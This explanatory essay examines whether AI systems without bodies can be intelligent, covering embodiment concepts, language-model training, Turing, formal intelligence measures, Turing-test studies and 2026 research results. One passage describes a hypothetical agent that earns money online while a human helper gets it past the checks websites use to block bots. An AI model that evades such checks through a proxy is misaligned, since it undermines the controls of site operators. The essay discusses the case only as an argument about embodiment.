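# Can an AI system without a body be intelligent, and how would its intelligence differ from ours?

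## What counts as a non-embodied system

A non-embodied AI system has no body of its own with which to sense and move through the physical world, though it may take in text or images and act through software. The best-known examples are large language models, which are neural networks (programs built from many adjustable numerical connections). Developers train them on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and usually train them further to give helpful and accurate answers. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether such a system can be intelligent and how closely its intelligence would resemble a human's.

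Some of that disagreement comes down to words. No machine has a body if the word means a living organism, but every computer has one if it means anything physical. The meaning of "intelligent" varies too. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) treat emotion, consciousness and the ability to set new goals as features of human intelligence and not of intelligence as such. They therefore allow that a program that cares about nothing and only follows instructions could be intelligent if it reaches its goals effectively. Someone who uses "intelligence" to mean what people have will not accept this. "Useful" is a less demanding term, since a pocket calculator is useful but nobody calls it intelligent. Usefulness also depends on the job, so a system that drafts contracts may be no help with a blocked drain.

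### Meanings of "body"

In *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, the cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke (2003) distinguished six notions of embodiment. Under the broadest, a system is embodied if it and its environment can each disturb the other's state. Software meets this condition, but so does a granite outcrop on the Antarctic tundra, since the wind acts on the rock and the rock alters the flow of air. This suggests that the definition is too broad to tell us anything about minds. Under another notion, a system is embodied if it gained its competence in the environment where it developed, a condition that some programs might meet. Requiring a physical body excludes software but includes chairs and tables, so the roboticist Rodney Brooks also required sensors and motors that connect the system to the world.

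Stricter views require a body like an animal's. Ziemke's example is a small wheeled robot that researchers built to model how crickets find their way to a sound. It looked nothing like a cricket, but the builders set its two microphones as far apart as a cricket's ears, and that spacing reduced the internal processing the robot needed to respond to the right frequencies. The strictest view is that only living organisms have the kind of body that matters, which would exclude a humanoid robot as well as a chatbot.

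Writers on current AI define embodiment differently. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), a paper from Meta by Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, counts animated avatars as embodied, along with robots and smart glasses, but not a web-only agent with no visual form. *6G Communication Networks Enabling Embodied Agents* (2026) requires direct contact with the real physical environment and excludes simulations. Ma and Narayanan mention "virtual embodiment" but then define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, which a virtual body lacks. The physical definition is more useful here because most arguments about bodies concern contact with real things. Under this definition, simulated bodies are the borderline case.

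Every model runs on physical computers, but Ma and Narayanan say this does not by itself make a model embodied, because a program's computations do not depend on the physical form of the machine. A language model gives the same answers if it is moved to another building, whereas moving the cricket robot's microphones would change how the robot behaves.

### From a mind without inputs to a robot

The cases below run from a mind with no contact with anything to a machine that can pick up a cup.

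| Case | What it senses | What it can change | Do its actions alter what it senses next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined mind with no inputs | Nothing | Nothing outside itself | No |
| Text-only language model | Text from a user or a program | The text it produces; anything further only through a reader | Only in that its own words, and any reply to them, become new input |
| Multimodal model | Text plus images, sound or video | Text, and in some models images or sound | As for a text-only model; it does not point the camera |
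| Software agent | Web pages, files, error messages, screenshots | Files, programs, online accounts, messages to people | Yes, within software |
| Agent with a simulated body | The state of the simulated body and its surroundings | Its posture and the objects in the simulation | Yes, under the simulation's rules |
| Robot | Readings from cameras and from touch, force, motion and sound sensors | Physical objects and its own position | Yes, in the physical world |

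The philosopher David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, calls a mind with no inputs a pure thinker and uses the idea to ask whether thought depends on the senses. Nobody has built such a mind, and a language model does not qualify because it has inputs and outputs.

It is harder to say whether those inputs amount to a sense. Chalmers separates three things that ordinary seeing and hearing combine: input from outside, felt experience, and a picture-like form of representation. Text that reaches a language model is input from outside, so the model already has a sense in the loosest meaning of the word. Images add less than one might expect, because an image file also arrives as digits, and it is just as unclear whether any experience goes with it.

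A text-only model has a limited feedback loop, because each piece of text it produces becomes part of the input for the next. But this loop includes no feedback from the outside world. If the model predicts that a bridge will hold, the loop doesn't test that prediction on a real bridge.

Software agents do meet resistance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt. It describes a language-model agent as a model plus a "harness", an ordinary program that passes the model's commands to other software and returns the results as new input, repeatedly and without human intervention. An agent repairing a program might run it, receive an error message, change a line and run it again. The error message comes from outside the model and results from the agent's own action.

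In late 2026, language models, multimodal models and the software agents built on them are all in wide use. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, assume that every reader has dealt with one as an assistant or agent, and van Duijn and colleagues describe agents at work in medicine, logistics and finance. The model trained only on text is becoming something of an idealisation, and van Duijn and colleagues use "LLM" for systems that also process images and tool commands. Animated avatars and smart glasses are on the market too, but general-purpose robots are further behind. Fung and colleagues wrote in 2025 that robotic agents were "poised" to address labour shortages, which implies that they were not yet doing so on any scale.

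Definitions of non-embodied AI tend to describe an older kind of system. *Towards general embodied intelligence* (2026) contrasts embodied AI, which learns by interacting in real time, with "disembodied" models that rely on static datasets and adapt poorly to changing conditions. That description fits a text-only model in its first round of training, but it fits a software agent poorly because an agent interacts constantly, though not with physical things.

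A system without a body can still rely on someone who has one. Smart glasses put a camera and microphone on a person, who does the moving. Ma and Narayanan imagine a language-model agent that tries to earn money online by selling code and data processing. A cooperative human transfers the money, verifies identities and gets past the checks that websites use to block bots, but all the ideas have to come from the agent. Ma and Narayanan take the example to show that the agent needs no body. That seems right for the planning, but the scheme still depends on a human with a body to do the other tasks.

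### How a language model learns

Developers begin with an enormous amount of text and a model whose parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, have random values. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. For example, "learning" may be a single token but more commonly splits into "learn" and "-ing" (*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, 2026). English words are often single tokens, but a twelve-word German title of Einstein's that Jurafsky and Martin use as an example splits into 27.

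The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that marks a position in a space of many dimensions. From the vectors for the text so far it computes a probability for every token that might come next. For the opening "So long and thanks for", an illustration in Jurafsky and Martin gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The training program compares this prediction with the token that actually follows in the text and computes a penalty:

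penalty = −log p(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

Using natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.82 if the next word in the text is "all" and about 2.53 if it is "that", to which the model gave a low probability. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable in that context and the others less probable. It repeats this over the whole collection of text, a stage developers call pretraining.

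Nobody tells the model what any word means, but its vectors come to reflect meaning to some degree. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with vectors that are close together. People use both "hard" and "difficult" when writing about steep hills and decisions, so a model that predicts well will treat the two words alike. Vision-language models extend the method to pictures. In one common version, the model receives an image and a caption and must predict whether they belong together. Training on many such pairs brings images and matching descriptions close together in a single vector space.

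To produce text, a program repeatedly runs the model, picks a token according to the probabilities and adds it to the text. In the example above, after "all" is added, the model assigns "the" a probability of 0.77.

After pretraining, a model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. So developers train it further on hundreds of thousands of questions and instructions paired with good responses. Then they reward the answers that people prefer. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the usual procedure: people rank a model's outputs, developers train a separate "reward model" on the rankings, the reward model scores the language model's new answers, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Many developers add a similar stage for reasoning.

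During pretraining, the model's predictions change only its own parameters, because the text it predicts is already written. In the reward procedure just described, the model's output also affects a score, which stands in for the judgement of people, who have bodies.

### Turing on bodies and education

The idea of a thinking machine without a body is as old as the field. In a 1948 report, the British mathematician Alan Turing considered building a "brain" largely without a body. He also considered replacing every part of a man with machinery, including television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers and wheels. This robot's brain, a digital computer, would be so large that it would have to control the body from a distance. Brooks observes that more than sixty years later, dozens of research laboratories were running robots in nearly this way.

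Two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing proposed his imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. He liked that the game drew a fairly sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities. Near the end of the paper, he suggested building a machine like a child's mind and educating it. The machine would have no legs and might have no eyes, but he wrote that "we need not be too concerned about the legs, eyes, etc." He argued that the example of Helen Keller, the American author who was deaf and blind, showed that education can take place as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means.

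Helen Keller's case is weak evidence about machines with no senses at all. Chalmers points out that she had touch, smell, taste and the bodily senses, and that she was not born deaf or blind. Her teacher could therefore spell words into her hand. Her case supports the narrower claim that a pupil can learn without sight and hearing. Turing did not strictly need more than that, since he made two-way communication a condition. The case does not show whether a pupil could learn without any sense except a channel for text.

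The teaching method Turing described is closer to present practice. A reward signal would make the machine more likely to repeat whatever had led to it, and Turing noted that this did not presuppose any feelings on the machine's part. But he thought rewards and punishments alone carried far too little information, so he wanted a separate "unemotional" channel through which the machine could receive language. Language models learn mostly through something like that second channel, and rewards come later.

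Turing thought that senses might still be worth giving to a machine. "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" ends with two ways to begin. One is to start machines on an abstract activity such as chess. The other is to give them "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach them English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. Turing did not know which was right and thought that people should try both. He did not foresee a machine that would learn English without having things pointed out to it.

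### What is in dispute

Few people still seriously doubt that such machines can do much of what an educated person does at a desk. People disagree about whether this makes them intelligent, because some judge intelligence by results, and others by how a system gets them or by whether it has a life to lead. Someone who accepts that a machine is intelligent may still deny that its words mean anything to it. This objection raises the symbol grounding problem, which Coelho Mollo and Millière state as the question of how a system's outputs could have any meaning beyond what human readers project onto them.

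Even if a system without a body is intelligent and its words have meaning for it, its mind might still be very odd by human standards, because everything it knows about hunger or the weight of a suitcase comes from people's descriptions. How much it would resemble us is therefore a separate question.

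## Definitions of intelligence and whether they require a body

Experts have never agreed on a definition of intelligence. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, recalls that two dozen prominent psychologists gave somewhat different definitions in 1986. No experiment can settle this disagreement, but some definitions are more useful than others. IQ scores help predict academic performance, which is a good reason to keep a definition that IQ tests can measure. A definition may also let us compare two systems, or help someone decide whether to trust a program with a company's accounts. Chollet complains that dictionary definitions confirm that people are talking about the same thing but give researchers nothing to measure or aim at.

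Like any other criterion, having a body belongs in a definition of intelligence only if including it helps people predict or choose something. If two systems do equally well at everything we might ask of them, calling only the one with a body intelligent doesn't help. But if systems without bodies kept failing in ways that their test scores did not reveal, it would be reasonable to require a body.

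### Success in many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition that they distilled from many others: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." To make this exact, they picture an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well things are going for the agent. The agent replies with an action. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible, and its intelligence is

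Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, which is a rule giving the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, which is a rule giving the probability of each observation and reward after any such history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
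- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, averaged over the ways the interaction might go.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The program runs on a fixed "reference machine", an idealised computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's total score.

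Simple environments therefore count most. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but no intelligence test would accept that answer.

Here is a toy case with only three environments, whose shortest programs are 2, 3 and 3 bits long. (Real tasks of these kinds would need vastly longer programs.)

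| Environment | Weight | Text agent's expected reward | Robot's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Repairing a program | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Washing the dishes | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | | 0.325 | 0.2125 |

The text agent's total is 0.225 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.325 and the robot's is 0.075 + 0.025 + 0.1125 = 0.2125, so the text agent comes out as more intelligent. If washing the dishes had a weight of 1/4 and answering questions 1/8, the text agent would get 0.2125 and the robot 0.2875. If the weights stayed the same but program repair were replaced with folding laundry, at which the text agent scores 0 and the robot 0.9, the totals would be 0.225 and 0.3. Either change reverses the order, although neither machine has changed.

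Legg and Hutter knew that a different reference machine could change how agents rank, because it changes which programs are short. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the effect can be drastic without such a restriction. For example, a world could behave normally until the agent does anything at all, then give it zero reward forever. Some reference machine gives this world nearly all the weight, and on that machine doing nothing scores as close to the maximum as you like. The same construction works for any other behavior a computer could carry out. Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but they knew of no accepted test for a natural one.

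Others object to the weights themselves. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for weighting them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the agent with the highest possible score would be a terrible driver because it starts out knowing nothing specific about Earth. A self-driving car's software would outperform it on our roads but do worse in nearly every other environment.

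Legg and Hutter clearly did not think this definition required a body, since they wanted a measure that would cover "disembodied systems such as chat-bots" as well as dogs and flies. They place no limits on an agent's sensors, its means of acting or its inner workings. A body matters only for tasks that need one, so in the toy case the text agent loses only the points for washing dishes. Even that loss depends partly on what the agent is connected to. The agent in the formula is only a rule for choosing the next signal, so we could count the robot's cameras and motors as part of the environment. If someone connected the text agent to the robot's arm, its score for dishes would depend on how well it chose the commands.

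The full measure depends even less on having a body than the toy version does. It gives the most weight to environments with the shortest programs, such as one Legg and Hutter describe that rewards an agent for alternating between "up" and "down". Chess gets a small weight, and a kitchen would get a far smaller one. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would do very well compared with some learning programs, because much of the human brain is set up to process information from human sense organs.

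The definition is less helpful for practical decisions because nobody can compute K, and therefore the score, exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to derive a workable test from it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but the test still requires choosing a reference machine.

### Efficiency in learning new skills

Chollet thinks that measuring skill, even across many tasks, does not measure intelligence, because developers can give a system as much skill as they want at a known task by supplying enough data or built-in knowledge. We can infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used a general ability to learn it. We can't infer the same about a program whose developers built it for chess.

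Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Leaving out the details, each task contributes

value of the task × expected [skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

and the system's intelligence is the average over the tasks in question. Generalisation difficulty measures how far a good solution to new situations differs from the simplest solution that would have worked in training. Priors are the useful information that the system had at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it received while learning. If two systems reach the same skill at the same task and one of them needed half as much information in total, it scores twice as high.

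This formula doesn't mention a body either. Chollet says a system's inputs and outputs can be those of an animal's or robot's sensors and motors, or they can be coloured grids, as in the puzzles he proposed as a test. He considers reflexes such as a baby's grasp "too specific to be of interest" to anyone not building an artificial human body.

Chollet does think some knowledge of the physical world matters, however. Drawing on developmental psychology, he holds that people are born expecting objects to move as connected wholes, to persist, and not to pass through one another. They also start with a sense of small numbers and simple geometry, and they expect other creatures to have goals. He argues that a fair comparison between people and machines should assume this innate knowledge and no learned knowledge. Evolution presumably gave us this innate knowledge because our ancestors had bodies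 to feed and protect, but Chollet wants programmers to build it in directly, so a machine would not need a body to have it.

A body might still help a system learn faster. Ma and Narayanan, who argue that intelligence does not need a body (discussed below), concede that learning about gravity from images alone is "extremely inefficient compared to embodiment". This matters more under Chollet's definition than under most, because he measures how efficiently a system learns. But it is not decisive, because he counts experience by how much relevant new information it contains, not by how long it lasts. A robot that learned faster only because its sensors supplied more information would not score higher unless it also gained more skill from the same amount of information.

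Chollet argues that any measure of intelligence applies to a chosen range of tasks, and that the value of one range over another is subjective. A text agent will score lower on a test that includes cooking and carpentry than on one that covers only law and mathematics.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is nothing more than that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the puzzles used to measure efficient learning may test only an aptitude for puzzles of that kind. Chollet himself says that many definitions may be valid and that his is meant to guide research. I find the efficiency definition most convincing as a way to predict performance on unfamiliar work. An employer has much more reason to care how fast a candidate learns if the job changes every month than if it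 consists of one fixed task.

### A profile of human abilities

Another approach is to list what people can do and test machines for it, since ours is the only general intelligence that anyone has studied in depth. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The list has ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing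 new long-term memories.

Hendrycks and colleagues left out touch and motor skills because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors or means of acting. They did not apply that rule strictly, since vision and hearing make up a fifth of the score. Most of the working-memory points also involve images or sound, so a model that handles only text could reach about 70% at best. A multimodal model could earn the rest without a body. For example, one test shows a picture of a suitcase and asks which path the zip should follow, without requiring the model to close it.

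The theory itself includes bodily abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of sixteen broad abilities from the research behind the theory, and five of them concern smell, touch, the sense of movement, and the speed and control of movement. Adding those five with equal weight would lower GPT-5's total from 57% to 38% if it scored zero on them. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable.

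How the scores are combined also matters. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence means adequate ability in every area, so a high score in one cannot make up for a severe lack in another. On that view, adding touch and movement to the list of areas would lower the score of a system without a body much more than it would under a plain average.

The profile shows a model's particular weaknesses. For example, an employer who learns that a model cannot store new memories knows not to expect it to remember last week's instructions without help. But the profile is a poor guide to physical work. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks, which would require robots.

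### Grounding and interaction without a body

Ma and Narayanan argue that a system with four properties would satisfy five established definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's. The properties are motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that none of the four requires a body, although three require grounding, by which they mean a consistent link between symbols and something outside the symbols.

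Motivation requires ranking some situations as better than others. A model that only predicts text has no such ranking, so the ranking has to come from outside, for instance from people's ratings. Staying alive can be treated as one difficult goal among many. Prediction doesn't require connecting words to the things they refer to, because language models predict text very well from its statistical patterns. To understand causes, a system has to act, observe what changes and act again. Its environment must follow consistent rules, but it can consist of files and websites. Learning from experience requires a way to tell good results from bad ones and a way to get more of the good ones, and programs that taught themselves chess and Go had both.

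Ma and Narayanan's argument supports their claim that intelligence does not need a body better than their claim that it *requires* grounding. If the four properties are enough for intelligence, and a system can have them without a body, the first claim follows. The second follows only if at least one of the three properties that need grounding is necessary for intelligence, and showing that the four together are sufficient doesn't establish that. They reply that prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions, which is plausible, but they don't show that every other way of being intelligent would involve grounding.

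The four properties are also probably not sufficient for intelligence. Legg and Hutter describe a very simple program that records its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed in a table, and usually repeats whatever worked best. In a minimal sense, it has a goal, makes predictions, finds out what its actions lead to and learns from experience, but few people would call it intelligent. Ma and Narayanan need to say how much of each property is enough. Once they do, someone could argue that only systems with bodies will reach that level, but this would be a claim about engineering, and progress in software is evidence against it.

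Their premise about causes is too strong as well. Most people know that smoking causes lung cancer without having run a trial, because they rely on others' findings. Interaction is a good way to learn about causes but probably not the only one. This weakens the case that intelligence requires interaction but doesn't affect the case against needing a body.

Another problem is that Ma and Narayanan's idea of grounding rules out very little. If human ratings can supply grounding, most chatbots already have some, whether or not the word "hunger" means anything to them. Ma and Narayanan say their argument does not depend on whether text alone can give words meaning, but someone who thinks intelligence requires understanding what one is talking about will want that question answered first.

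Some other definitions of intelligence clearly lead to different conclusions. The psychologist Howard Gardner counted bodily skill as one of several intelligences, so a system without a body lacks at least that one. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela regarded living itself as a process of cognition, which makes an organism's body part of cognition. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) starts from Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's definitions but argues that general intelligence is not a property of computational architecture alone, partly on the grounds that people build their concepts by sensing and handling the things that words stand for. Neither of those two definitions mentions a body, so anyone who argues from them that intelligence requires one needs a further claim about what it takes to perform or learn well.

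Ma and Narayanan expect artificial intelligence to arise first in systems with bodies, because a rich and consistent digital world is hard to build. They may not have needed to concede this. So far, software agents have come closer than general-purpose robots to having the four properties Ma and Narayanan describe, and they have done so using a digital world that people had already built for other reasons.

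### General, humanlike and conscious

Much of the argument about machines goes wrong because people use "intelligent" to mean something more specific. A system can be intelligent within a narrow range. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played very well but would have been useless if the rules had changed, and Legg and Hutter give it a very low score for that reason. General intelligence means doing well, or learning well, across a wide range of tasks. Both Chollet and *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) treat it as a matter of degree. On this view, whether current AI already has general intelligence depends on how wide a range of tasks and how good a performance someone requires.

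People are not fully general either. Chollet compares the mind to an athlete's body, which can run, swim and climb but could not survive on Venus. We are good at finding a short route between points on a map but bad at finding the longest one, and almost nobody can solve a packing puzzle in four dimensions. A system without a body has different limits, but limits alone can't rule out general intelligence, or people would not have it.

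A system could be very intelligent and very unlike us. Legg and Hutter mention the common criticism that a machine may have to fake typing errors and pretend to be bad at arithmetic to pass Turing's imitation game. In one such contest, a judge took a person for a machine because the person knew too much about Shakespeare. We also overlook abilities that don't resemble ours. Chollet's example is the camouflage of an octopus, which is complex and adaptable but does not strike people as intelligent. Of the four definitions, only Hendrycks and colleagues' takes a human adult as its standard.

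None of the four definitions includes consciousness, in the sense of having experiences. Legg and Hutter say that consciousness matters for their purpose only if it measurably affects performance, though they add that this does not mean it doesn't exist. A newborn baby is presumably conscious but would fail nearly every test that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, and if a machine passed them all, we still would not know whether it feels anything.

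## Whether good performance is enough to show intelligence

Legg and Hutter judge an agent by its results, and a system without a body can produce many kinds of results through a keyboard. By that standard, the case for calling such a system intelligent rests on its task competence, meaning how well it performs tasks, regardless of how it does them. That case became much stronger during 2026. But it relies on the premise that good performance is enough to show intelligence, which philosophers have disputed for decades.

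### The imitation game

Turing's game originally had three human players. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions, and an interrogator tries to work out which is which while the man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. He proposed this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

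Turing's best argument for the imitation game is that the examiner can ask follow-up questions. A machine that prints a sonnet may only be replaying a recording. Turing imagined an examiner asking the machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of its sonnet. The machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Teachers use oral exams like this to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it parrot-fashion. Turing thought few people would dismiss a machine that could keep answering like this.

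In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen ran the game with modern programs. Nearly 500 people took part, some undergraduates and the rest recruited online, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Each interrogator used a split screen to chat with a person and a program at the same time. After five minutes, or fifteen in a separate replication, they had to say which was the person. If interrogators could not tell the two apart at all, they would choose the program half the time.

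| Program | Instructions | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Play a given character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Play a given character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules | – | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No character | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 was given a character to play, interrogators judged it to be human significantly more often than they did the real people. Even without a character, both newer models fooled interrogators more often than the roughly 30% of the time that Turing predicted.

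However, this result is weaker evidence of intelligence than it seems. Telling GPT-4.5 to play a character doubled its score without making it any better at reasoning, and ELIZA did slightly better than GPT-4o, a far more capable program. Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a program seems. The successful models won partly by making mistakes as a person would, which is not an ability he thinks Turing had in mind. A five-minute chat also leaves little time to question a program in depth.

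### One standard for people and machines

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal *Nature*, rely on much more than the imitation game. Their argument has three steps:

1. We judge that other people are intelligent from how they behave, talk and solve problems. We don't look inside their heads.
2. A fair comparison applies the same standard to machines.
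3. Current language models meet that standard, and we have more evidence about them than we usually demand about a person.

Chen and colleagues conclude that language models have general intelligence to the extent that individual humans do. They think that no single test settles the matter, but that evidence accumulates. Johnson, writing for their university, describes three levels of this evidence. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. The second includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve. In February 2026 Chen and colleagues held that the best models had reached the first two levels. They do not require a machine to be free of errors or to master every field, because no person is infallible or knows everything. They also do not require it to work as a brain does,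 because they consider the brain only one way to build a mind.

Critics also say that general intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues reply that this view reflects a bias in favour of humans. They argue that we would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio, and that we would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his intelligence was undiminished.

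Readers of Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, thought this argument was too hasty. Will Conner pointed out that Hawking had a body. He could see and hear, and he had grown up walking and handling things before his illness. His case shows that someone can lose most movement and remain brilliant, but not that a mind could become intelligent without ever having moved. The brain in a vat raises the same difficulty. If a surgeon took it from an adult, it learned what it knows with a body. If someone grew it in the vat, it is closer to a language model, but it is much less obvious what we should say about it.

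Conner added that people who say intelligence requires a body need not mean a human body. Some say it because they think general intelligence requires getting feedback from one's surroundings and adapting to it. This is a better reason than appealing to some special property of flesh, but it doesn't exclude software agents, which get such feedback from the programs they run.

Another reader, Daniel Story, noticed a problem with Chen and colleagues' definition. They start from the common idea that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. Controlling one's movements is arguably one of those tasks, and a bodiless alien would fail at it. So they judge intelligence by human abilities but call it bias when someone includes motor ability. They could answer that movement is not cognitive, as Hendrycks and colleagues assume, or that "almost all" allows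 for an exception. Either answer is defensible, but it limits their conclusion to intellectual work, which is only part of what people do with their minds. *Turing cycles*, a blog post on the comment, argues more generally that human-level intelligence consists of many intertwined abilities, so machines may have it in one sense and lack it in another.

### What these systems have done

By the end of 2026 there was also good evidence at the third level. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) lists important open problems in mathematics that AI agents have solved, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Some of the people who prompted the agents had no formal mathematical expertise.

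The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is a good example because the statement is fairly simple. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names up to three switches and requires at least one of them to be in a given position, for example "switch 4 is on, or switch 9 is off, or switch 12 is on". The question is whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. There are 2^n settings, so with 100 switches a program that tried them all might need about 10^30 attempts. Computer scientists had found better methods, but these only reduced the exponent by a fixed proportion. The hypothesis was that nobody could ever do fundamentally better:

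there is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT puzzle in 2^(cn) steps

*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of an algorithm that breaks this limit, with no human input. The exponent in the algorithm's running time becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as n grows, so for any positive constant c, the algorithm is faster than 2^(cn) on large enough puzzles. A model at OpenAI reached a nearly identical proof on the same day, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, and both companies verified their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that the algorithm is still too slow to settle P versus NP, because its running time grows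 faster than any fixed power of n.

Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi around 25 years earlier, was less cheerful than his colleagues. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), he said he would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof, because that thinking is often more valuable than the solution. This is a fair thing to want from a colleague, but the proof is correct whether or not its discoverer can explain it.

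To test something closer to everyday research, Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics. Each had an answer that was hard to guess but that a program could check, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent with web access, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Without the web, it got 46. In one problem, the agent had to take an earlier paper's equations for a five-dimensional spacetime, adapt them to four dimensions, and solve them numerically without the program failing at the end points. One of that paper's authors had needed about a day to do this.

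Chandra and colleagues call the test's problems "turn-the-crank" problems because known techniques are enough to solve them. A physicist normally does such a calculation after deciding which questions are worth asking and turning one of them into something that can be calculated, but here people had already done that work for the agents. Some contributors had also used AI to work out their answers, so a few answers may have leaked.

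AI models are also completing longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (November 2026) found that the horizon on its largely software tasks had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for public models, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. The figures are imprecise. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that METR's estimate of 12 hours for an earlier model had a range of 5 to 66 hours. Lee also notes that such tests use self-contained tasks with clear goals and checkable answers, which many real jobs lack.

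Real work does seem harder for these systems than benchmark tasks. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. METR defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, and by that standard these results suggest a horizon of a few hours at most. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures like these to argue that forecasters have relied too heavily on benchmarks. The gap between benchmarks and real work is large, but both are intellectual work, and the agents have improved at both. In March they had completed only 23% of the shorter research tasks and 13% of the longer ones. Some of that improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to give the agents.

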